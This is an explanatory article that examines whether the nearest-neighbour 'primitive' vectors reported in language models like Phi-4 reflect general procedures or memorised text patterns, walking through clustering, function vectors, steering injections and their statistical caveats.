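# Are the algorithmic primitives found in transformers real abstractions or memorised patterns?

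## What is an algorithmic primitive, and what would count as having learned one?

An algorithmic primitive is a small operation used as a building block in a longer procedure, such as looking up a distance, adding two numbers or picking the nearest city from a list. The term is used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained machine learning models. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) report in *AlgoTrace* that large language models solve multi-step problems by chaining such operations. They extract a vector for each operation, and when they add that vector to the model's internal activity, the output shows more signs of the operation. Their leading example is moving to the nearest unvisited city in the travelling salesperson problem.

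This result could mean that the vector switches on a general procedure, or that it retrieves a pattern the model memorised from its training text. Deciding between these interpretations requires some knowledge of how these models produce text and a fairly precise definition of what it means for a model to have a procedure.

### How a transformer writes text

Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this process produces the whole output, whether it is an essay, a proof or a delivery route.

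Each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the embedding as a context-free definition, which holds general information about the token but none about the words around it. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron combines the information gathered at the current token and adds associations stored in the model's weights.

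An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the current token it computes a query, which encodes the kind of information needed there. At every earlier token it computes a key, which encodes the kind of information that token holds, and a value, which carries the content. The head copies a large share of a token's value when its key matches the query well. For instance, if a model is about to write the distance between city 5 and city 4, a head might match that pair of cities to the sentence in the prompt that gives their distance and copy the number. Phi-4, the Microsoft model on which Lippl and colleagues did most of their work, has 40 layers with 40 heads in each.

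Both parts of a layer add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing itself. It carries information between layers, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The additive design of the stream makes the AlgoTrace experiments possible, because a researcher can add her own vector at some layer and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

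A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so attention heads can still retrieve a subtotal from 200 tokens earlier, and the model can spread a long calculation over many runs of the network. The responses that Lippl and colleagues analysed were typically 500 to 6,000 tokens long. In one of them, the model proposes a route, lists its six legs and keeps a running sum: 68, 100, 136, 164, 206.

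A trace like that looks like an algorithm at work, and it may be one, but Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning unrelated to the computation that produced the answer. Evidence about the text is therefore not automatically evidence about the internal computation, or vice versa.

### The travelling salesperson problem

The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city in a set once and returns to the start, given the distance between each pair of cities. *An Analysis of Several Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, 1977) studies the version in which distances are the same in both directions, never negative, and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct road. The problem is NP-hard, and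 the best exact methods known at the time needed time that grows exponentially with the number of cities. Listing every tour quickly becomes impractical, since six cities allow 60 different tours, nine allow 20,160, and thirteen allow almost 240 million.

People therefore use heuristics, methods that run quickly and usually give a decent tour. The nearest-neighbour heuristic is among the simplest. Rosenkrantz and colleagues state it in three steps:

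1. Start at any city.
2. Move to the closest city not yet on the path, and repeat until none remains.
3. Return to the starting city.

Lippl and colleagues print one six-city instance in full, as the prompt the model receives. The heuristic starts from city 0 and runs as follows. The second column contains all 15 distances in the instance.

| Current city | Distances to the cities still unvisited | Next city | Length so far |
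|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 to city 1, 45 to city 2, 45 to city 3, 42 to city 4, 37 to city 5 | 5 | 37 |
| 5 | 29 to city 1, 42 to city 2, 31 to city 3, 26 to city 4 | 4 | 63 |
| 4 | 28 to city 1, 38 to city 2, 46 to city 3 | 1 | 91 |
| 1 | 36 to city 2, 27 to city 3 | 3 | 118 |
| 3 | 32 to city 2 | 2 | 150 |
| 2 | none left, so back to city 0 at 45 | 0 | 195 |

The tour is 0-5-4-1-3-2-0, with a length of 195. Checking all 60 tours shows that it is also the shortest. The second shortest is 201 and the longest is 244, so even a valid tour picked at random is within about 25% of the optimum.

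This coincidence makes it hard to tell how a model solves the problem. A model would answer 195 whether it followed the nearest-neighbour heuristic from city 0, checked every tour, or had seen this instance before and repeated the solution, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the three it did. In one trace excerpt that Lippl and colleagues reproduce, the model calls the route 0-5-4-1-3-2-0 "best", but the excerpt doesn't include the distances that would show which instance the route belongs to. Even if it belongs to this one, all three explanations would account for the model's answer equally well.

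Small changes to the problem make the explanations imply different tours. Nearest neighbour ignores the trip back to the start when choosing the next city. If the distance between cities 0 and 2 were 60 instead of 45, it would take the same route, now 210 long, while an exhaustive search would find a tour of 204. The starting city also matters, since the heuristic returns a tour of 211 from city 1 on the original distances.

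Rosenkrantz and colleagues proved that, under the triangle inequality, the nearest-neighbour tour of n cities is at most ½⌈log₂ n⌉ + ½ times as long as the shortest tour, where the brackets mean rounding up. This bound is twice the shortest length for six cities and two and a half times for thirteen. They also constructed families of instances on which the ratio keeps growing with the number of cities, so no fixed multiple covers every case. For the general problem, Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich (2001) proved in *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* that for any number of cities from two upward, there is an instance on which nearest neighbour finds the worst possible tour.

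### What the word "primitive" covers

Eberle and colleagues, who proposed the research programme that AlgoTrace carries out, use the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules for turning inputs into outputs. They define primitives as the basic elements needed to carry out a particular algorithm, which are found by repeatedly breaking it down. Primitives, they say, should be mostly domain-general, meaning useful across many kinds of task. They include copying, detecting a repeated element and retrieving a stored association among the examples already known from transformers.

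AlgoTrace defines a primitive slightly differently, as "a minimal computational operation observed in a reasoning process", whether in the written trace or in the model's internal activations. Under the 2025 definition, primitives are the parts an algorithm needs, whereas under this 2026 definition they are operations that recur in a model's behaviour. This makes the newer definition easier to apply, but an operation can satisfy it without belonging to any algorithm the model carries out. Lippl and colleagues acknowledge that the primitives they find do not always map to a known algorithm.

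Neither definition specifies how small "minimal" is. Picking the nearest unvisited city could count as one step, or as several, since it involves keeping track of the current city, excluding those already visited, retrieving the remaining distances and comparing them. Lippl and colleagues define primitives at the level where an intervention can induce them. They think they can induce "go to the nearest neighbour", but doubt that anyone could induce "go to the nearest neighbour, but only from the second city".

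"Nearest neighbour" can refer to either a primitive or a whole heuristic. The primitive is a single move to the closest unvisited city. The heuristic repeats this move until no unvisited cities remain, then returns to the starting city. A model could learn the primitive without being able to repeat it reliably for a whole tour.

Eberle and colleagues place their programme within the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation for information-processing systems. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, here finding a short tour. The algorithmic level describes the steps it takes, such as nearest neighbour or exhaustive search. The implementation level describes the machinery that carries out those steps, which in a transformer means particular heads, perceptrons and directions in the residual stream. Claims about primitives belong to the algorithmic level.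 Results at the computational level cannot settle them, because different algorithms can produce the same tour, as they do in the six-city instance.

### Stored answer, template, rule of thumb, procedure

If a model answers the six-city prompt correctly, at least four different things inside it could be responsible. A small edit to the prompt helps to tell them apart. Raising the distance between cities 0 and 5 from 37 to 44 makes city 4 the closest to city 0, and the nearest-neighbour tour becomes 0-4-5-1-3-2-0, with a length of 201.

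A *stored answer* is a link from a particular prompt, or one very like it, to its solution. The extreme case is Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. After the edit, a model with only a stored answer would still give the old route, which starts with city 5.

A *text template* is a stock way of writing up a solution. Explanations of nearest neighbour, for example, tend to use much the same wording: start at the first city, the closest is X, go to X, the closest remaining city is Y. A model could reproduce this wording and fill the gaps with plausible cities and numbers. After the edit, its trace would still read like the heuristic, but the city it called closest might not be the closest.

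A *narrow rule of thumb* computes its answer from the input, but is correct only over a limited range. For example, a model might compare distances correctly only when they have two digits, because of a quirk in how it represents two-digit numbers. It would still handle the edited instance correctly. If every distance were multiplied by 100, the correct tour would stay the same, but the rule might fail.

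A *general procedure* compares the distances from the current city to each unvisited city and picks the nearest, whatever the cities are called and however large the numbers are. It gives the right next city after both changes, and would still do so if the prompt replaced the numbered cities with invented names.

Whether a transformer has learned an algorithmic primitive does not depend on whether the ability came from training data, because training produces both general procedures and stored answers. A model can therefore learn something from data without memorising it. Grokking, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, illustrates the difference. For a long stretch of training, a network appears only to memorise its examples. Then it abruptly begins to answer unseen ones correctly, and its internal complexity typically falls. The training examples stay the same throughout, so the change is in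 what the network has learned from them.

Nearest neighbour is an algorithm, although calling it a "heuristic" can cause a similar confusion by suggesting that it isn't. It has definite steps and always halts, and Rosenkrantz and colleagues show that it runs in time proportional to the square of the number of cities. It does not guarantee the shortest tour. A model that followed every step correctly and ended on a tour of 211 would have made no mistake in the procedure, whereas a model that named the wrong city as nearest would have made one even if it happened to end on 195. Tour quality and correct execution are separate measurements, and only correct execution bears directly on whether the model has the primitive.

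A single model may well contain all four. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word, learn statistics of short word sequences and pick up shallow correlations, and they argue that more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside these. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism a model uses on a given task, rather than where language models as a class belong. For the travelling salesperson problem, that means examining each operation separately. Phi-4 could, for example, add up distances by a general method but choose its next city by a rule that holds only for small maps.

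## How was a nearest-neighbour primitive found in a language model?

To look for operations, Lippl and colleagues ran model-written text through Phi-4, sorted the model's internal activity into groups, and named the groups after what the model seemed to be doing at those points. The vectors they added to Phi-4's activity come from some of these groups.

Most of the experiments use Phi-4, released in December 2024, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that Microsoft trained further on reasoning and released in April 2025. Lippl and McGee did most of their work as interns at Microsoft Research. Some experiments also use Llama-3-8B (2024) and several Qwen3 models (2025). All of these models are small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and larger models released since may work differently.

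The travelling salesperson responses came from *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a benchmark study with 100 instances at each level of difficulty. The same study supplied responses to AIME, an American mathematics competition, and to 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of logical clauses. Lippl and colleagues generated only one set of responses themselves, for a task in which models look for the shortest path through a graph.

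### Sorting activity into 50 clusters

For every token in a response, Lippl and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 17 of Phi-4's 40 layers. This gave them one vector of more than 5,000 numbers per token. They grouped these vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, set to find 50 clusters. K-means starts with 50 centre points and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this sum small:

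Σₜ ‖hₜ − μ₍c(t)₎‖²

Here hₜ is the vector at token t, c(t) is the cluster that contains the token, and μ is the centre of that cluster. The sum adds the squared distance between each token's vector and its cluster's centre, so it is small when the tokens in each cluster have similar activity.

The method assumes that Phi-4's activity is similar whenever the model carries out the same operation and different when it carries out another. K-means can't test this assumption because it returns 50 clusters from any data, even data with no natural groups, so separate evidence is needed to show that a cluster corresponds to an operation.

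The clustering that produced the nearest-neighbour primitive used only five responses, all by Phi-4-Reasoning. At typical lengths, five responses would give about 2,500 to 30,000 vectors. Lippl and colleagues recorded activity in Phi-4 even when Phi-4-Reasoning had written the text, so the nearest-neighbour cluster describes Phi-4 reading another model's solution. That suits the later experiments, which inject the vector into Phi-4, but it is only indirect evidence about what happened inside Phi-4-Reasoning as it wrote.

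### Naming the clusters

Lippl and colleagues read the tokens in each cluster and named some of the clusters. They called cluster 37 `nearest_neighbor` because its tokens appear where the text identifies the closest city or a nearest-neighbour tour. They called cluster 26 `generate_new_path` because it usually comes just before a new candidate tour, and cluster 15 `compute_distance` because it comes before the total length of a tour.

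A cluster's tokens do not always reveal its role. Lippl and colleagues named cluster 35 `compare_or_verify`, although it mostly contains the final length of a tour. Only some totals fall into it, and the sentence after one of those usually compares or checks something, so they guessed that the cluster might help to trigger the checking.

They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the clusters. For each cluster, they sampled 50 tokens, showed GPT-4o each one with the 15 tokens on either side, and asked for a description of ten words or fewer. They report that these labels agree well with their own. For cluster 37, however, GPT-4o proposed "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which could describe either nearest neighbour or a comparison of whole tours. They also told GPT-4o that the excerpts came from travelling salesperson solutions and asked for their "algorithmic role", so an algorithmic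 label was likely whatever the cluster contained. Even so, when they had a language model sort the 46 clusters that were common enough to label, it attributed eight to linguistic patterns such as punctuation and city names.

To find out which clusters tend to follow one another, Lippl and colleagues next counted how often a token in one cluster comes directly before a token in another, and arranged the resulting probabilities in a 50-by-50 table. They then used spectral clustering, which groups items by the strength of the links between them, to combine clusters that often follow each other into larger groups, which they call meta-clusters. On the travelling salesperson problem, most transitions stay inside one meta-cluster, and the meta-clusters match recognisable stretches of the solution, such as proposing a tour or adding up its length. In one example response, the second half cycles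 through the same few meta-clusters. This is what one would expect from a model that repeats a routine, though text with a fixed layout would produce the same cycles.

### Function vectors

To turn a cluster into a vector, Lippl and colleagues adapted a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). Todd and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given the pairs hot–cold and big–small, followed by the word "fast", a model tends to write "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. They wanted to know which attention heads carry information about what the task is.

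Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and average each head's output at the last token of the prompt.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might come with "small". The model is now less likely to give the right answer.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
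4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.

In symbols, the effect of a head a on a shuffled prompt p̃ with correct answer y is

effect(a) = P(y | p̃, with a replaced by its average) − P(y | p̃)

If replacing one head raised the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.16, its effect on that prompt would be 0.06. The average from step 4 is the head's average indirect effect. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept the top ten heads. They added those heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum that task's function vector.

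Adding a function vector to the residual stream makes a model perform the corresponding task without any examples. Todd and colleagues report results for six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating English into French, putting verbs into the past tense and forming plurals. Without examples, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. These figures cover only the words that each model gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

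The antonym vector is the same whether the input word is "hot" or "fast", so it can't contain the answer. The model has to combine the vector with the input word to find the antonym. Todd and colleagues therefore describe a function vector as something that triggers a procedure, not as the procedure itself. They also found that the vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, and they take this as a sign that the vectors depend on further computation in the layers that follow.

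*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) still adds scaled function vectors in this way, but computes a separate one for each prompt. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors worked across 20 prompt templates, though with more variable results. Later work has shown that function vectors are less abstract than they first seemed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson extracted vectors for the same concept from different input formats and found that they pointed in nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated, directions.

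### From a cluster to a primitive vector

The word tasks have a clear set of prompts to average over, but a long solution to a travelling salesperson problem doesn't. Lippl and colleagues therefore averaged over the tokens in a cluster. For the nearest-neighbour vector, they collected the tokens that fell into the nearest-neighbour cluster across 200 responses, half from each Phi model. They then computed two averages:

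z̄ₐ = (1/N) Σₜ zₐ(t)

v = (1/35) Σₐ z̄ₐ

In the first line, zₐ(t) is the output of attention head a at token t, and N is the number of tokens in the cluster. This line gives the head's typical output when the text is at a nearest-neighbour step. The second line averages these typical outputs over 35 chosen heads to give the primitive vector v. Todd and colleagues summed the heads' outputs, whereas Lippl and colleagues averaged them, but this changes only the vector's length.

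Phi-4 has 1,600 attention heads. Lippl and colleagues chose the 35 with the largest average indirect effect on the same six word tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French, past tenses and plurals. They did not choose heads for their effect on routes or distances, so they couldn't have picked heads because they happened to produce the desired result on tours, but the vector may leave out heads that matter for choosing a city. The case for function-vector heads comes from learning from examples. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) notes that Yin and Steinhardt argue these heads are mainly responsible for the model's performance in that setting. A travelling salesperson prompt contains no worked examples, so Lippl and colleagues are assuming that the same heads carry the relevant information there.

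The vector probably also contains more than the nearest-neighbour step. Lippl and colleagues did not subtract the average activity over the rest of the text, so every vector they extracted from travelling salesperson solutions will include whatever is common to all those solutions.

### What happened when they injected the vectors

Injection follows the formula

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is the primitive vector, α is the strength of the injection, and h′ is what the later layers receive. A positive α should make the operation more likely and a negative α less likely. Lippl and colleagues applied this at each token as Phi-4 wrote its response.

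In the main experiment, Phi-4 was given the problem followed by some randomly generated tours, as if it had already written them, and continued from there with a vector added. A program then measured six behavioural hallmarks, which were the share of tours that were nearest-neighbour tours, the number of distinct valid tours, how soon the first sum of distances appeared, how soon the final answer began, the number of words to do with verifying, and the number to do with comparing. Negative numbers in the two timing rows mean that the behaviour came earlier.

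| Hallmark | `nearest_neighbor` | `generate_path` | `compute_distance` | `final_answer` | `compare_verify` | `compare_verify2` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest-neighbour tours | **+56.1%** | +4.8% | +22.2% | +23.2% | +37.9% | +29.5% |
| Number of tours | +72.0% | **+143.9%** | +36.5% | +34.8% | +43.6% | +48.4% |
| Position of first sum | −73.6% | −76.0% | **−86.5%** | −29.8% | −62.8% | −64.9% |
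| Position of final answer | −4.5% | +18.4% | −47.4% | **−81.5%** | −7.0% | −13.7% |
| Verifying words | +104.3% | +25.0% | +198.9% | +82.6% | +655.4% | **+706.5%** |
| Comparing words | +125.6% | +12.2% | +79.3% | −37.8% | **+1103.7%** | +526.8% |

Each column stands for one injected vector. In every row, the largest change (in bold) comes from a vector whose name matches the behaviour. The nearest-neighbour vector raises the share of nearest-neighbour tours by 56.1%, and the path-generation vector raises the number of tours by 143.9%. Subtracting a vector can have the opposite effect. For example, subtracting the distance vector made Phi-4 less likely to compute a distance.

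All these percentages are relative to Phi-4's behaviour without injection. If 20% of its tours were originally nearest-neighbour tours, a 56.1% rise would bring the share to about 31%, not 76%. The very large increases in the last two rows are in word counts, which can easily multiply when they start low.

Each figure is also the largest effect across six layers and all the positive strengths that Lippl and colleagues tried. They chose the layer and strength separately for each cell, so the figures for one vector can come from different settings. Picking the largest of many results tends to exaggerate an effect, because chance raises some of them. This may partly explain why nearly every vector seems to promote nearly every behaviour.

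Lippl and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with each vector at the setting that best induced its own hallmark. At its best setting, the nearest-neighbour vector still raised the share of nearest-neighbour tours by 56.1%, but the number of tours fell by 4.2% instead of rising by 72%. So the vector changed which tours Phi-4 wrote but hardly changed how many. The distance vector, at its best setting, made Phi-4 start adding up distances sooner but stop proposing tours altogether.

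The nearest-neighbour result depended on the injection setting. When Lippl and colleagues fixed the injection at layer 17 and strength 1.25 for all vectors, the share of nearest-neighbour tours rose by only 0.7%, while most of the other vectors still had a clear effect on their own hallmark. They report that the nearest-neighbour vector works better at a slightly earlier layer, and suggest that different primitives may be used at different depths. That is plausible, but the 56.1% still comes from a well-chosen setting rather than a typical one.

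The nearest-neighbour hallmark is still one of the more demanding of the six. A tour counts as nearest-neighbour only if it visits the cities in the right order for the distances in the prompt, whereas Phi-4 could raise its count of verifying words by writing "check" more often. Lippl and colleagues also ran controls to test whether the vectors merely make certain words more likely.

### How Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning differ

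The clusters also give a way to compare models. For each response, Lippl and colleagues calculated the share of tokens in each cluster, and called the resulting list of 50 shares an algorithmic fingerprint. They measured the difference between two fingerprints f and g with

χ(f, g) = Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² / (fᵢ + gᵢ)

For each cluster i, the formula squares the difference between the two shares and divides by their sum. The division gives more weight to differences in rare clusters. If a cluster covers 4% of one response and 1% of another, it contributes 0.018. A cluster with shares of 24% and 21% has the same gap of three percentage points, but contributes only 0.002.

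By this measure, Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions to the travelling salesperson problem are all similar, while Phi-4's fall into two groups. In one, Phi-4 tries to list and compare every possible tour. In the other, it makes a guess and doesn't try to improve it.

The text of Phi-4-Reasoning's responses also suggests that the model uses nearest neighbour. Lippl and colleagues found that the first five tours in a response included a nearest-neighbour tour much more often for Phi-4-Reasoning than for Phi-4, especially with more than eight cities. They also measured the number of edits needed to turn a nearest-neighbour tour into each tour the model proposed. For Phi-4-Reasoning, this number was lowest for the early tours and grew as the response went on. The model seems to start with the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 and then change it piece by piece in search of a shorter one.

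If a model follows the nearest-neighbour heuristic, it should do best when the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 is close to the shortest one. Lippl and colleagues found this pattern, even after allowing for the number of cities, and it was strongest for Phi-4-Reasoning. This evidence doesn't depend on the clusters or vectors, so it independently supports the idea that Phi-4-Reasoning's behaviour follows the heuristic. But because the evidence is only about behaviour, it can't show how the model picks each city.

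Some clusters respond to more than the token itself. In the brute-force solutions, Phi-4 often writes a distance before the leg it belongs to, as in "36 (1 to 2)". To produce the 36, it has to work out which leg comes next and then find its length. Phi-4-Reasoning tends to write the leg first, which leaves only the length to look up. One cluster is active just before distances that precede their legs but not before distances that follow them, although both are two-digit numbers. This fits the idea that clusters track operations, but the layout of the text also differs between the two cases, so the cluster could be tracking that instead.

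The mathematics problems suggest that some clusters depend on a model's writing style as well as on the operation being performed. Lippl and colleagues gave two separate clusters the same name, `solve_equation`. One is much more common in Phi-4-Reasoning's responses, and the other in Phi-4's. If clusters corresponded to operations alone, solving an equation should belong to the same cluster whichever model wrote the solution, particularly since the activity came from Phi-4 in both cases. Similarly, one of the 3-SAT clusters consists largely of logical expressions written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that Phi-4 uses more than Phi-4-Reasoning does.

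### How stable the clusters are

Lippl and colleagues checked how much their choices of layer, number of clusters and number of responses mattered. For each alternative, they calculated how different every pair of responses was, then correlated these differences with those from other settings.

Layers 10 to 25 gave similar results to one another, as did layers 30 to 40. The paper uses layer 17 because the middle layers separated Phi-4's brute-force and guessing responses more clearly, while the later layers mostly separated one model from the other. Using 30, 50 or 100 clusters made little difference, and the results for 50 and 100 had a correlation above 0.98. The results for five responses correlated at 0.9945 with those for 25 or 50, so the small sample seems to have been enough.

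These correlations show that responses that look alike under one setting also look alike under others, but individual clusters could still change. Tokens were, however, sorted into clusters consistently once the clustering used at least five responses. With 100 clusters instead of 50, the cluster that most distinguishes Phi-4-Reasoning still concerns nearest neighbours, and GPT-4o labelled it "Selecting shortest path or edge based on distance". Nearest-neighbour clusters also appeared in runs with nine and thirteen cities. The clusters are therefore unlikely to depend on one setting, but they could still reflect writing style rather than an operation, because style could be just as stable.

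Lippl and colleagues repeated the clustering on six-city solutions by Qwen3-8B, a model from a different developer. They found five meta-clusters and described the most prominent cluster in each. These clusters concern the choice of strategy, the markers around the model's reasoning, the distances between cities, the retrieval of those distances for a calculation, and the running totals. The last three consist largely of plain numbers, so the method again separated similar tokens by how the text uses them. None of the five labels mentions nearest neighbours. The Qwen3-8B results support the claim that the pipeline works on another model, but they provide much less evidence about whether that model has the nearest-neighbour primitive.

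### What Lippl and colleagues conclude

Lippl and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models "may be supported by a compositional geometry of algorithmic primitives". They mean that researchers can represent the operations as vectors and combine them by adding and subtracting. They also report that some vectors work on tasks other than the one they came from. They infer from the differences between the two Phi models that training on reasoning strengthens a model's ability to apply such operations across domains.

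They name two limitations besides the primitives that match no known algorithm. They studied only a few tasks, all of which a model solves in several written steps, and these may not represent reasoning in general. They combined vectors only by simple arithmetic, although operations inside a model may interact in more complicated ways.

They also accept that the models may rely on amortised reasoning, which means reusing inferences from similar problems in the training data instead of working out each new problem. Microsoft did not train Phi-4-Reasoning specifically on the travelling salesperson problem, but either Phi model's training text could have included many worked nearest-neighbour solutions. If so, the nearest-neighbour vector might make Phi-4 more likely to produce text like those solutions.

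## Does the nearest-neighbour vector carry a procedure or only favour certain words?

The nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour tours in Phi-4's output by up to 56.1%. At least three mechanisms could explain this:

- *Favouring words.* The vector makes Phi-4 more likely to write particular words, such as "nearest" or "closest".
- *Selecting a strategy.* The vector makes Phi-4 more likely to use a strategy it already has, and other parts of the network carry the strategy out.
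- *Executing the strategy.* The vector reproduces activity that Phi-4 uses to find the nearest city, so the model would pick wrong cities without that activity.

Like the antonym vector, the nearest-neighbour vector can't contain the answer, because Lippl and colleagues add the same vector on every instance. If it helps execute the procedure, it must contribute something more general, such as a signal that makes attention heads attend to the smallest distance in a list.

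Three tests would help to tell the mechanisms apart:

| Test | If the vector favours words | If it selects a strategy | If it helps to execute the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector just before the output layer | Same effect as in the middle layers | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Add the vector when the prompt already asks for a nearest-neighbour tour | Same choice of cities | Same choice of cities | Fewer wrong cities |
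| Remove the matching activity, then ask which city is nearest | Answers stay correct | Answers stay correct | More wrong answers |

In the first test, no later layers can process the vector, so it can only change the scores of words. In the other two, the prompt already specifies what Phi-4 should do, so any change in its accuracy would have to come from how it carries that out. Lippl and colleagues ran only the first test.

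Even the first test needs careful interpretation, because a model's output becomes part of its input. If the vector makes Phi-4 write "I'll start with the nearest city", the model may then follow the heuristic without further help from the vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Starting each answer with "To", without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vectors they trained for earlier layers changed the model's final activity in a different direction, so a favoured first word may not explain their effects.

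### How much of the effect comes from words

To measure how much each vector can do just by favouring certain words, Lippl and colleagues added it at the end of the residual stream, just before the matrix that turns the stream into word scores. They tried eleven strengths, from 0.5 to 1,000, and subtracted the largest effect of this late injection from the largest effect of injection in the middle layers. For nearest neighbour, the middle-layer effect was a 56.1% increase, and 33.2 percentage points remained after the subtraction, so late injection must have produced a 22.9% increase. If 20% of Phi-4's tours were originally nearest-neighbour tours, late injection would raise the share to about 25%, and middle-layer injection would raise it to about 31%.

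They also tried to rebuild each vector from the words it favours, as Todd and colleagues had done for their word tasks. They applied the output matrix to the vector, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turned the 100 highest scores into probabilities. Then they searched for a new vector that would produce the same probabilities and injected it in place of the original. The rebuilt nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour tours by 21.1%.

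This table shows how each vector affected its own hallmark in these controls and at one fixed setting. Negative numbers mean the behaviour came earlier, except in the row for verifying words.

| Vector and hallmark | Best setting | Left after subtracting late injection | Rebuilt from 100 tokens | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nearest_neighbor`: share of nearest-neighbour tours | +56.1% | +33.2% | +21.1% | +0.7% |
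| `generate_path`: number of tours | +143.9% | +73.9% | +62.0% | +58.4% |
| `compute_distance`: position of first sum | −86.5% | −44.8% | −71.9% | −85.9% |
| `final_answer`: position of final answer | −81.5% | −63.5% | −16.2% | −60.5% |
| `compare_verify2`: verifying words | +706.5% | +516.3% | +71.7% | −26.1% |
| `compare_verify`: comparing words | +1103.7% | +1059.8% | +2458.5% | +30.5% |

Lippl and colleagues conclude from the late-injection control that a "latent procedure" causes the behaviour. The control suggests that later layers contribute to the effect, since they lie between the two injection points. But selecting a strategy and executing it would both involve later layers, so the control can't distinguish selection from execution. The 33.2% may also be somewhat too high, because the middle-layer figure is the best of six layers, while the late figure comes from only one place.

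The subtraction makes the nearest-neighbour vector look more specific. In the main comparison, the vector with the next largest effect on nearest-neighbour tours was `compare_verify`, at 37.9%. After the subtraction, the next largest was `final_answer`, at 12.8%. Much of the other vectors' effect on nearest-neighbour tours therefore seems to come from favouring certain words.

The rebuilt comparing vector had more than twice the effect of the original, so its favoured words are enough to explain what it does. The rebuilding test can therefore detect such cases, which makes the weaker result for nearest neighbour more informative. However, late injection accounts for only 43.9 of the comparing vector's 1,103.7 percentage points. The two controls evidently measure different things, perhaps because a rebuilt vector can still affect later layers. Their close agreement for nearest neighbour, at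 22.9% and 21.1%, may be partly a coincidence.

### The choice of layer and strength

Lippl and colleagues say nearest neighbour is the only primitive that fails at layer 17 and strength 1.25, and they explain that it works better at a slightly earlier layer. In their own figures, `compare_verify2` also appears to fail there, since it lowered the number of verifying words by 26.1%. The two verification vectors also raised the share of nearest-neighbour tours more than the nearest-neighbour vector did, by 8.9% and 5.8%.

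If the explanation about earlier layers is right, it counts against the idea that the vector only favours certain words. A vector that acts directly on word scores should work at least as well near the output as in the middle of the network, but one that selects a strategy has to be added before the layers that respond to it. By layer 17, Phi-4's next operation may already be determined, though it is still detectable in the activity there. This would explain why k-means could find a nearest-neighbour cluster at layer 17 while adding the vector there did so little.

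But the preference for earlier layers comes from the same search that produced the 56.1%, and such a search can produce a large effect by luck. If a vector did nothing, and chance alone moved the share of nearest-neighbour tours with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of 30 independent settings would still show a rise of about 20% on average. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the settings aren't fully independent and the exaggeration would be smaller. How much Phi-4's tours vary by chance is unclear, because the main results have no margins of error.

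The usual remedy is to choose the layer and strength on some problems and measure the effect on others. Until someone does this for the nearest-neighbour vector, its typical effect size remains uncertain. Lippl and colleagues found some further support for such an effect in a separate experiment, where they gave Phi-4 only the problem, without the randomly generated tours, and injected the vector throughout the first 500 tokens of its response. The share of nearest-neighbour tours rose in this experiment too, so the effect doesn't depend on the random tours.

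A vector that works on average can also have the opposite effect in some cases. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. A steering vector is any vector that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, so primitive vectors are one kind. For each set, Braun computed a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This proportion ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

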